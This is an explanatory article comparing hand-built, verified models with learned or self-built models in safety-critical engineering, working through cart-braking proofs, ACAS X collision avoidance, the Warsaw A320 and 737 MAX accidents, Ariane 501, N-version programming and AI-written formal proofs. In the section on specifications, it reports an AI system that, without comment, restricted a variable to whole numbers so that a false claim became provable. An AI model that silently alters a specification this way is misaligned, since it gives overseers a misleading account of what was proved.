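# Hand-built verified models and learned or self-built models in safety-critical AI

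## What a model is, and who builds it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines among its examples. All of them depend on predictions by people or machines, such as how far a train will roll once the brakes come on, or how fast a reactor will heat up when a pump stops. A model is the description that yields such a prediction.

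For most of the history of safety engineering, people wrote models by hand, as equations or logical rules, and other people checked them. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the model to data instead. Some AI researchers want the machine to build or revise its own model while it runs. Engineers can prove theorems about a hand-built model, but it covers only what its builders thought to include. A learned model can cover situations that nobody knew how to write down, though people may be unable to say exactly what it contains.

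### A cart that has to stop

A cart travels in a straight line at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. If the brakes slow it at a constant rate b, it stops after a distance of v²/(2b), where v is its speed when braking starts. On a dry surface b is 8 m/s², so the cart needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. On a wet surface b is 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m.

A model of the cart takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The state s is the cart's position and speed, and the action a is the braking command. The simplest model is deterministic, meaning that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, s′ = f(s, a). Over a short time step Δt, the speed falls by bΔt and the cart moves forward by vΔt − ½bΔt². Repeating this step until the speed reaches zero gives the same 25 m stopping distance.

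Suppose, though, that nobody knows whether the surface is wet. The model can return a set of possible next states, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. If b can lie anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s², the cart stops between 25 and 50 m away, and the model doesn't specify which distance is more likely. Alternatively, the model can return a probability distribution over next states, written p(s′ | s, a). If the surface is wet one day in ten, the model gives a 90% chance of stopping in 25 m and a 10% chance of needing 50 m.

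Whether the cart counts as safe depends on the choice of model. If the obstacle is 40 m ahead when the cart starts braking, the deterministic dry-surface model predicts a stop with 15 m to spare. The set-valued model allows a collision at up to 9 m/s. The probabilistic model gives a one-in-ten chance of collision, an estimate only as reliable as the weather records behind it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, suggests using sets for the parts of the world that are hard to predict, especially human beings. This makes safety harder to prove, because the proof must hold for every behaviour in the set.

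The cart also cannot measure friction directly, so it has to infer it from a camera image of a shiny floor. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, describes the usual remedy, in which the system estimates a hidden state from its history of observations and actions and predicts from that state. In a learned model, the hidden state is often a list of numbers whose meaning no engineer chose. One well-known system from 2018 compressed each 64 × 64 image into 32 such numbers. To prove something about wet floors, an engineer must first find out whether and how those numbers encode wetness.

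### World model, self-model, controller

A world model predicts what will happen in a system's surroundings, given the present state and an action. In current AI writing the term nearly always means a learned model, but the cart's braking equations also meet the definition. The prediction must depend on the action. A video generator that shows a cart rolling convincingly to a halt is no use for braking decisions if its output is the same whether or not the brake is applied. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the robotics literature, excludes systems that merely generate plausible video, and *OpenWorldLib* (2026) says that researchers apply the label too loosely.

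A self-model is a system's description of its own body, software, state or competence, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. Self-models and models of the world easily overlap. In the cart example, the figure b depends on the floor, but also on the cart's own load and brake-pad wear. A half-second delay between the command and the brakes engaging adds 10 m to the stopping distance. A description of the surroundings alone would omit that delay, as well as the fact that the cart's camera mistakes wet concrete for dry one time in fifty. People write most self-models today, as calibration tables and fault checks, but the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson holds that capable machines will have to build their own.

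The controller chooses the action. *WoW* (2025), which presents a learned world model for robots, separates the model from the controller in its notation, with one function for the next state and others for the policy, the rule that picks actions. A controller doesn't need to contain a model. "Brake when the obstacle is 25 m away" is a complete controller, even though an engineer used a model to work out the 25 m. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, also produces a controller that, as Zidan and colleagues explain, acts without explicitly predicting what its actions will do.

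Even so, nobody can establish that such a controller is safe without some model of the world. An inspector can confirm from the code alone that the cart commands full braking whenever its range sensor reads 25 m or less, but whether the cart then hits the obstacle depends on the world outside the code. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, while most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes.

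### What "safety-critical" demands

No machine is perfectly safe, so safety engineers work towards a tolerable risk, where risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. The best-known number comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that an airliner's systems are acceptable. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. One aircraft flying without pause would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

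The number comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave one per ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically, and divided by a hundred to get one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA keeps this figure because the aircraft built under it have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the numbers are guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and that meeting them does not by itself show compliance.

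The billion-hour figure is also limited to failures that engineers can treat statistically, such as a valve that sticks or a relay that burns out. A design mistake, such as assuming that a cart will run on a dry floor, has no such failure rate, because the cart fails on every wet day when it has less than 50 m to stop. For errors in requirements and design, the FAA relies on what it calls development assurance, a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking them and checking the design against them. It requires more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Exhaustive testing may be enough for simple equipment, but the agency accepts that it can be impossible for complex and highly connected systems. A wrong model is a design error, so development assurance governs most questions about models.

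Learned components do not fit well into either regime. The National Academies committee notes that on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, and judges the gap between that and one in a billion "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because one figure counts errors per picture and the other counts failures per hour, and a vehicle sees many pictures before it has to act. But successive pictures of the same wet floor are likely to produce the same error, so the errors do not cancel as independent ones would.

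 Established methods check software against a specification, and nobody writes a specification for the contents of a trained network.

### Verification and validation

Verifying a design means showing that it satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. Validating it means showing that the property and assumptions fit the real world and the real need. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies both terms to models, where verification compares a model with its specification and validation compares it with the real world in light of its intended use.

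For the cart, the claim to verify might be that it does not hit the obstacle if the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² and braking starts at least 25 m away. Algebra is enough to prove this. Validation checks whether the brakes deliver 8 m/s² in a particular warehouse, which requires measuring them there. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver less than 8 m/s², the theorem is still true, but the cart that brakes at 25 m hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

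Engineers therefore state an operating domain, the set of conditions they have designed or approved the system for, such as "dry floors only". They could also assume 4 m/s² everywhere and brake at 50 m, which covers both surfaces but means stopping early on most days.

### Who made it, and how anyone checked it

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, framed the dispute in terms of transparency. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes what he took to be a common view. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but people can run further checks, including mathematical proof, on a system they can inspect. The most capable methods, including neural networks, tend to be the hardest to inspect, and hand-coded logical rules the easiest. Muehlhauser argued that reliability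 should come before capability where failure is serious, and the view he described favours investing more in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer.

He cautioned that 200 logical rules may be easy to read, but 100,000 may be no clearer than a statistical model of the same size. He also asked whether the type of method reliably predicts transparency at all. In the online discussion that followed, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter objected that transparency was only a means to validation, and another proposed that a system is transparent exactly when people can write valid proofs about its behaviour. A third preferred outside testing, because reviewers who read source code trust its comments and variable names. The reply gave the example of quicksort, a common sorting algorithm that runs fast on a thousand random lists, although an attacker who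 knows its structure can construct a list that makes it very slow.

Muehlhauser's second doubt points to two separate questions that the word "transparent" covers, one about a model's origin and the other about checking it. People may have written the model, a training run may have produced it before deployment, or the system may build it during operation. Any of these origins can go with any answer to the question about checking.

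| Who made the model | No proof | A proved property |
|---|---|---|
| People (hand-built) | A cart simulator that an engineer wrote and tuned until the runs looked right | The braking equations, with a proof that the cart stops within 50 m if b is at least 4 m/s² |
| A training run before deployment (learned) | Genie, which generates interactive worlds after training on internet video | A small network that predicts stopping distance, with a proof that it never predicts less than v²/8 at any speed up to 20 m/s |
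| The system in operation (self-built) | A cart that re-estimates b after every stop and relies on the new figure at once | A cart that re-estimates b under a rule which provably never lets it assume more than 4 m/s² |

The hand-written simulator may contain a sign error that anyone could find but nobody has looked for. The small network has better evidence, although its proof relies on the formula v²/8, which is a hand-built model. In the last cell, the proof covers the update rule, because the future estimates do not yet exist when the engineers do their work.

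The boundary between the rows is not perfectly sharp. The braking equations are hand-built because people wrote down their structure and assumptions, but the 8 m/s² in them came from measurements. NASA counts the data that go into a model as part of the model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This is too strong for verification, because a proof about a network's fixed numbers holds whatever process produced them, but it is a good point about validation. Whoever writes the braking equations can note "dry floor" beside the 8 m/s², and an inspector can object. If all of a learned model's training data came from dry floors, the model has the same assumption built in without a note, and the inspector has to examine the data to find it.

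Whether regulators are ready to consider a model also depends on how it was built. WG-114, an AI working group at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, still lists its standard for machine learning in aircraft systems as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the first version will cover only frozen models, which no longer change once deployed, that learned from examples labelled with the right answers. That version would not cover a cart that revises its own estimate of b.

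## What a proof about a hand-built model shows

Engineers have proved far more about hand-built models than about any other kind. Formal verification, as this practice is called, needs three written inputs: a description of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a required property Φ. For the cart, S is the rule that decides when to brake, E describes how speed and position change under braking, and Φ states that the cart never passes the obstacle. Engineers then try to prove that S, running in E, satisfies Φ in every case, which logicians write as S ∥ E ⊨ Φ.

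A yes means that no run the model allows violates Φ, even if there are infinitely many runs. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a specific run that ends in a violation. Suppose an engineer claims that the cart, travelling at 20 m/s, always stops within 25 m if b is anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s². The wet-floor run, in which the cart hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, refutes this claim. The engineer then has to work out which input is at fault. The braking rule may be wrong, b = 4 may never occur on that floor, or the property may be stricter than necessary.

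A verification tool may also fail to produce a result. No algorithm can settle every question about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, so people often have to guide the proof by hand.

### Proving that the cart stops

Let x be the cart's position, v its speed and m the position of the obstacle. While the cart brakes, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −b. Once v reaches zero, the cart stays where it is. The property to prove is x ≤ m.

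Nobody can try every starting speed and distance, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. A suitable one is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Dividing both sides by 2b gives v²/(2b) ≤ m − x, so the invariant requires the stopping distance to be no longer than the remaining gap.

1. The invariant holds at the start. With v = 20, b = 8 and a gap of 25 m, both sides equal 400.
2. Braking preserves it. Let D = 2b(m − x) − v², the amount by which the right side exceeds the left. Its rate of change is −2b·v − 2v·(−b), which is zero. D therefore stays constant during braking, and if it starts at zero or above it remains there.
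3. The invariant implies the property. Since v² is never negative, 2b(m − x) cannot be negative either, and since b is positive, x ≤ m.

The argument does not rely on simulation. Steps 2 and 3 hold for any speed, any gap and any positive b, and only step 1 depends on the particular numbers.

A real controller doesn't watch the road continuously. Suppose it makes a decision at least every T = 0.1 s, and between decisions it either brakes or accelerates at up to A = 2 m/s². This makes the cart a hybrid system, one in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while the physical motion continues in between. The controller may now accelerate only if the invariant will still hold at the end of the interval. By then the cart will have travelled vT + ½AT² and reached a speed of v + AT, so the controller needs

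m − x ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s with b = 8, the right side is 2 + 0.01 + 25.50, or about 27.5 m. If the gap is smaller, the controller must brake. Most of the additional 2.5 m is the distance the cart covers in a tenth of a second, and the rest comes from its slightly higher speed.

The rest of the proof is by induction over decisions. Assume that the invariant holds at one decision. If the controller brakes, D stays constant. If it accelerates, D falls throughout the interval because the gap shrinks while the speed rises. The test above guarantees that D is still at least zero at the end of the interval, so it is at least zero throughout. Either way, the invariant holds at the next decision, and therefore at every later one.

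On a wet road, this cart's b might be only 4 while its software still uses 8. At 27.5 m from the obstacle, the controller accelerates for a tenth of a second, which the rule permits. It then brakes from 20.2 m/s with 25.5 m left. The cart needs 51 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 14.3 m/s, about 51 km/h.

Every line of the proof is still correct. Step 2 assumed that the cart's actual deceleration equals the b in the invariant, but on this road it doesn't. Here D falls by 8 for every metre the cart travels, so it drops below zero as soon as the brakes come on.

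The proof also assumes that the sensors measure speed and distance exactly, the brakes act without delay, and the obstacle stays still. An inspector can find and check each step where the proof uses one of these assumptions.

### Models that allow too much

One way to account for a wet road is to prove safety for a model broad enough to include it. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows every behaviour possible in the real system, and possibly more.

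To state this formally, take a detailed model in which the system can step from state s to state s′, and a function α that turns each detailed state into a simplified one by discarding information. The simplified model is a sound abstraction if two conditions hold:

- whenever s is a possible starting state of the detailed model, α(s) is a possible starting state of the simplified one;
- whenever the detailed model can step from s to s′, the simplified model can step from α(s) to α(s′).

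It follows, step by step, that every run of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified model. A simplified state counts as bad if any detailed state that maps to it is bad. So if the simplified model can never reach a bad state, neither can the detailed one.

A detailed model of the cart might include a map of the friction at every point on the floor. The simplified model omits the map, keeps only x and v, and lets the deceleration β take any value between 4 and 8 m/s² at any moment. The proof that this model is safe uses b = 4 in the invariant. During braking, D changes at the rate −8v + 2βv, which is never negative because β is at least 4. A cart that starts braking from 20 m/s with 50 m to go is therefore safe on any floor that keeps β in that range, even if the floor has not been mapped.

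The inference works in one direction only. Suppose the floor is dry except for one 5 m puddle, and the cart starts braking with 30 m to go and stops in 27.5 m. The simplified model still yields a counterexample in which the whole floor is wet, which cannot happen on this floor. Verification engineers call such a result spurious. In road traffic, this problem can make a model useless for proving safety, because if the model allows other drivers to do anything at all, some run always ends in a crash and no car passes verification. The modeller has to allow everything that can happen, but not so much else that nothing can be proved safe.

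Soundness also relates two descriptions, the simplified model and the detailed one, and people wrote both. If someone spills oil and the deceleration falls to 1 m/s², neither model covers the floor any longer. A mathematical proof can establish that the simplified model covers the detailed one, but only evidence from the warehouse can establish that the detailed model covers the real floor.

### Collision avoidance between airliners

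The same kind of reasoning works on real aircraft equipment. The FAA developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that gives the pilot an advisory when another aircraft comes too close, such as an instruction to climb or descend at a certain rate. The advice comes from a lookup table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the table has 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space, which produce at least half a trillion cases, and describes direct verification as infeasible.

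The computer scientist Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues instead wrote a model of aircraft motion by hand. They used it to prove which advisories are safe in which situations, without using the table. Anyone could then compare the table's advisories with the ones proved safe.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes each aircraft's boundary in their model as a cylinder wider than it is tall, like a hockey puck. A careful choice of reference frame reduces the three-dimensional encounter to a two-dimensional side view, which needs only the horizontal distance between the aircraft and their vertical motion.

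At the centre of the proof is a formula, here called L, that describes the situations in which an advisory is safe for good, meaning that the pilot will need no further advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the theorem, which has the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol.

The part in square brackets is a loop. On each pass, the system either issues a new advisory, which must satisfy L, or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star means that the loop may run any number of times. If L and some simple initial conditions hold at the start of the encounter, no collision ever occurs. L serves the same purpose here as v² ≤ 2b(m − x) does for the cart.

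L depends on how quickly the pilot is assumed to respond. As an illustration, suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height with a combined speed of 400 m/s, and one must gain 30 m of height to clear the other's puck. The advisory is to climb at 7.5 m/s, and the pilot reaches that rate by accelerating upwards at 2.5 m/s². This takes 3 s and gains 11.25 m, and the remaining 18.75 m takes another 2.5 s. If the pilot responds immediately, the advisory is safe when the edge of the puck is at least 2.2 km away. A reaction time of 5 s raises that distance to 4.2 km. Whether an advisory given at 3 km is safe therefore depends on the reaction time the modeller assumes, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* lists reaction time among the assumptions behind the original proofs.

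When Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with a version of ACAS X still in development, they found situations where the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. Such a conflict does not necessarily mean a collision, because L requires the first advisory to be enough by itself, whereas the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. To separate the serious cases from the harmless ones, the team also identified the advisories that a later one could still make safe. The findings gave developers specific table entries to examine before airlines relied on the system.

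The 2021 paper models the other pilot differently, treating the encounter as a game in which each pilot makes independent decisions. The other aircraft may therefore manoeuvre, perhaps out of confusion, in ways that make a collision more likely. An advisory that is safe when the other pilot is confused is also safe when that pilot cooperates, but fewer advisories meet this stricter standard. Other researchers have trained neural networks to replace the tables, but the safe regions cannot be used to show that a network's advice is safe until someone checks that the advice stays inside them.

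### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The software that controlled the braking devices worked as its designers had specified. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes both the specification and the landing in detail.

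An airliner slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if fully deployed in the air, so the A320's software kept both locked until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers had to define it using quantities that sensors do measure. The spoilers would extend only if both main landing gear legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required both legs to be compressed.

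This definition contains a small hand-built model of landing, in which an aircraft that has reached the runway soon has its weight on both legs or its wheels spinning on both sides. At Warsaw neither happened for nine seconds. A storm front was crossing the airport and other aircraft had reported sudden wind changes, so the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, while the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The left gear did not register contact until 1,525 m.

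During those nine seconds the aircraft covered 755 m without spoilers or reverse thrust, and the crew could not override the lock. The spoilers and reversers then deployed as designed. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down on the water-covered runway. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The investigators calculated that it would have needed about 310 m more to stop at the average deceleration it achieved.

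A proof that the software implemented its specification would have succeeded, and the accident would still have happened. To find the problem beforehand, a verifier would have needed a property such as "the spoilers extend within two seconds of the first wheel's contact" and an environment model that included a landing on one leg. With those inputs, a tool could have produced the Warsaw landing as a counterexample. The fix is less obvious, because a rule that releases the spoilers as soon as one wheel touches down might also release them during a bounce. The commission asked Airbus to examine an emergency override.

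The official report names the crew's decisions as the cause and lists the aircraft's design features, including this logic, among the things that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the cockpit instruments displayed it. The crew could still have abandoned the landing. The accident therefore does little to show that the designers chose badly, since no other rule has been shown to be safer overall. But it is strong evidence that software can meet its specification even when the specification's model of landing doesn't match conditions on the runway.

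### What proof used to cost, and costs now

For decades, few projects outside research could afford formal verification. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps the programs running on it apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about two lines of code per working day. The ACAS X proof needed hundreds of hours of human guidance, although the 2022 geometry paper derives a usable formula for the safe region automatically. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, completed a proof for another family of processors. It shows that, under a published list of assumptions, the kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation.

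Existing software was especially hard to verify. Kathleen Fisher, then a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, explained why to Muehlhauser in *Kathleen Fisher on High-Assurance Systems*. Many of the invariants that make a program correct exist only in the programmer's head, and someone verifying the program later may need a very long time to rediscover them. Programmers who know that someone will verify their code can also write it in a form that makes the proof easier. She advised designing such systems for verification from the beginning.

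Language models have since made it practical to verify much software that wasn't designed to be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, meaning the instructions that a processor runs. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them large numbers of generated inputs to provoke a crash. The team turned those tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of 239 test programs had to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs that it found.

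The proofs described in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, tests every step. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proof writing is an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

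These results are not directly comparable with the seL4 proof, which establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer every time, and the guarantee against crashes covers only the entry points that the fuzz tests use. Even so, a few weeks for 123 libraries is far less than 20 person-years for one small kernel. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove more demanding properties. These concern the security of the code behind the messaging service Signal, and include that only the intended parties can learn the keys they agree on.

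The Signal project also shows how much people still have to check. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour. The checker does not verify those 26,000 lines, so if one is wrong, a valid proof may still establish the wrong thing.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that no proof checker can determine whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. One of their examples is the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI system translated the claim into formal language and, without comment, restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. An engineer would make the same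 mistake with the cart by assuming both b ≥ 8 and b ≤ 4. No road meets both conditions, so the cart would be provably safe at any speed and any distance.

For software, people can answer the question about the model quite well, because a program's environment is largely a processor, and the processor's makers can publish an exact description of what each instruction does. Working from compiled code, as both 2026 projects did, also removes the risk that a proof concerns an idealized version of the program. There is no equally exact description of a warehouse floor, a runway in a storm, or a pilot's reaction time.

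Proofs that are quick to produce still help with physical systems. An engineer can redo the braking proof for many ranges of b, find the lowest value at which the cart can still do its job, and learn how much a better measurement of the floor would help. The cart can compare its actual deceleration with the assumed figure every time it brakes. But most of the work of making this cart safe is finding out how slippery the floor can get, and a faster proof writer does not speed that up.

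## Determinism and cross-checking

Advocates of hand-built models often name determinism as an advantage over neural networks. When people call software deterministic, they may mean any of four things:

- the same input always produces the same output;
- the output always arrives within a known time;
- a person can work out beforehand what the software will do;
- the output is correct.

Software can have some of these properties without the others. The rule "brake when the obstacle is 25 m away" is repeatable, fast and easy to predict, but on a wet floor the cart hits the obstacle every time. A version of quicksort that makes random choices takes different steps on each run but always returns a correctly sorted list.

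A frozen neural network can give repeatable results in a predictable time. Suppose a network takes the cart's speed and a floor reading, passes them through two layers of 50 units and returns a stopping distance. Ignoring minor steps, each run takes 2 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 2,650 multiplications, whatever the input. Its running time is therefore easier to bound than that of a hand-written route planner, which may search for longer in a cluttered warehouse. However, computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Language models also often pick words at random and write answers of varying length. Engineers can remove these differences by fixing the order of operations, the random seed and the maximum length.

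The network is much harder to predict. Nobody can tell from its 2,650 stored numbers what it will return for 13 m/s on a damp floor without running it or doing the same sums by hand. But the ACAS X lookup table is also too large for anyone to hold in mind, so determinism alone does not separate hand-built models from learned ones. Determinism lets engineers replay a failure exactly, but it also makes a design mistake repeat exactly.

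### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a deterministic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. According to John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, Boeing added MCAS to meet certification rules, which do not allow the pull that pilots need on the control column to fall as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. The MAX's engines sit far forward, and at steep angles lift from their casings reduces that pull, so MCAS was added to restore it.

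Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only when both the g-force and the angle between wing and airflow were high. To make MCAS work in gentler manoeuvres, Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, which left a single angle sensor to trigger the system. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the angle sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down soon after take-off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews could not recover, and 346 people died.

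While the investigations were still open, Rushby concluded that the software had met its requirements as far as anyone knew, much as at Warsaw. The fault lay in the requirements, which relied on a model of the pilot. Boeing had assumed that crews would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, though it had not told them how the system worked. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that these assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

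The aircraft carried a second angle sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the false reading. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and keeps MCAS off when the sensors disagree, but finding a wrong assumption about pilots requires a different kind of check.

### Ways of cross-checking

Engineers call a complete path from sensor to command a channel. When two channels disagree, the system can detect a fault but can't tell which channel has it, so it needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give two examples. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system after a persistent difference, because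 the crew could land safely without it. A system that must keep running can use three channels and follow the majority.

Channels may be identical copies or dissimilar designs built by different teams. Both protect against a broken part, but dissimilar designs are also meant to protect against design mistakes, on the theory that different teams will make different mistakes.

A system that compares different kinds of sensor needs a rule for combining their readings, and that rule can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly changed its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle"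 and "unknown", and never worked out the pedestrian's path.

People can also cross-check a model before it runs. Experts who did not write the braking equations can list the assumptions they find and compare their list with the authors'. Knight and Leveson cite a project in which two teams wrote separate specifications and tested mathematically whether the specifications agreed. These checks could catch a wrong assumption about pilots if the reviewers do not share it.

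### One shared failure in a hundred

Suppose that each of two channels fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

That is ten times better than the FAA's figure of one in a billion for catastrophic conditions. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that stops both channels at once, such as a flood, a power surge or a shared design mistake. The chance becomes

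0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷.

Nearly all of this comes from the shared causes, and it is a thousand times worse than if the channels failed independently. A third channel would not help if the same causes also stop it. To reach one in a billion with two channels, engineers would have to limit shared causes to about one in 11,000 failures.

Testing cannot confirm such a small fraction. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁷ double failures per hour, a pair of channels would run for about 1,140 years, on average, before producing one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

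Engineers have some reason to expect parts that wear out to fail independently, since two relays seldom burn out in the same hour. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (1991), a NASA-led study, cautions that this expectation does not automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design faults.

Identical computers can fail together, as they did on the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501. It carried two computers that measured its motion, one active and one on standby, both running the same software. On 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds into the flight, both tried to store a value related to horizontal speed that was too large for its 16-bit format, which has a maximum of 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the value had stayed within that limit. The standby computer shut down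 first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. The rocket's main computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

The designers had treated such an error as a random hardware fault, for which shutting down and switching to the spare is sensible. The spare was useless against this fault because it ran the same code on the same flight. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off.

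### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A different program in the standby computer might have saved Ariane 501. N-version programming runs several separately written programs and lets them vote. Its reliability depends on how often the programs fail together.

Knight and Leveson tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

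Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been shared failures on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

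Students from both universities made the shared faults. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

The experiment used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted similar faults but had never tested statistically whether failures coincided. They also pointed to the NASA-led study,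 which used methods close to those the critics recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

Voting can still improve reliability despite both results. According to the reply, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three using majority voting failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the measured rates, the group would have failed on roughly one. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but a safety case that assumed independence would have understated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

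In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight versions, written by models from several companies in three programming languages, passed the initial tests. At least two of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

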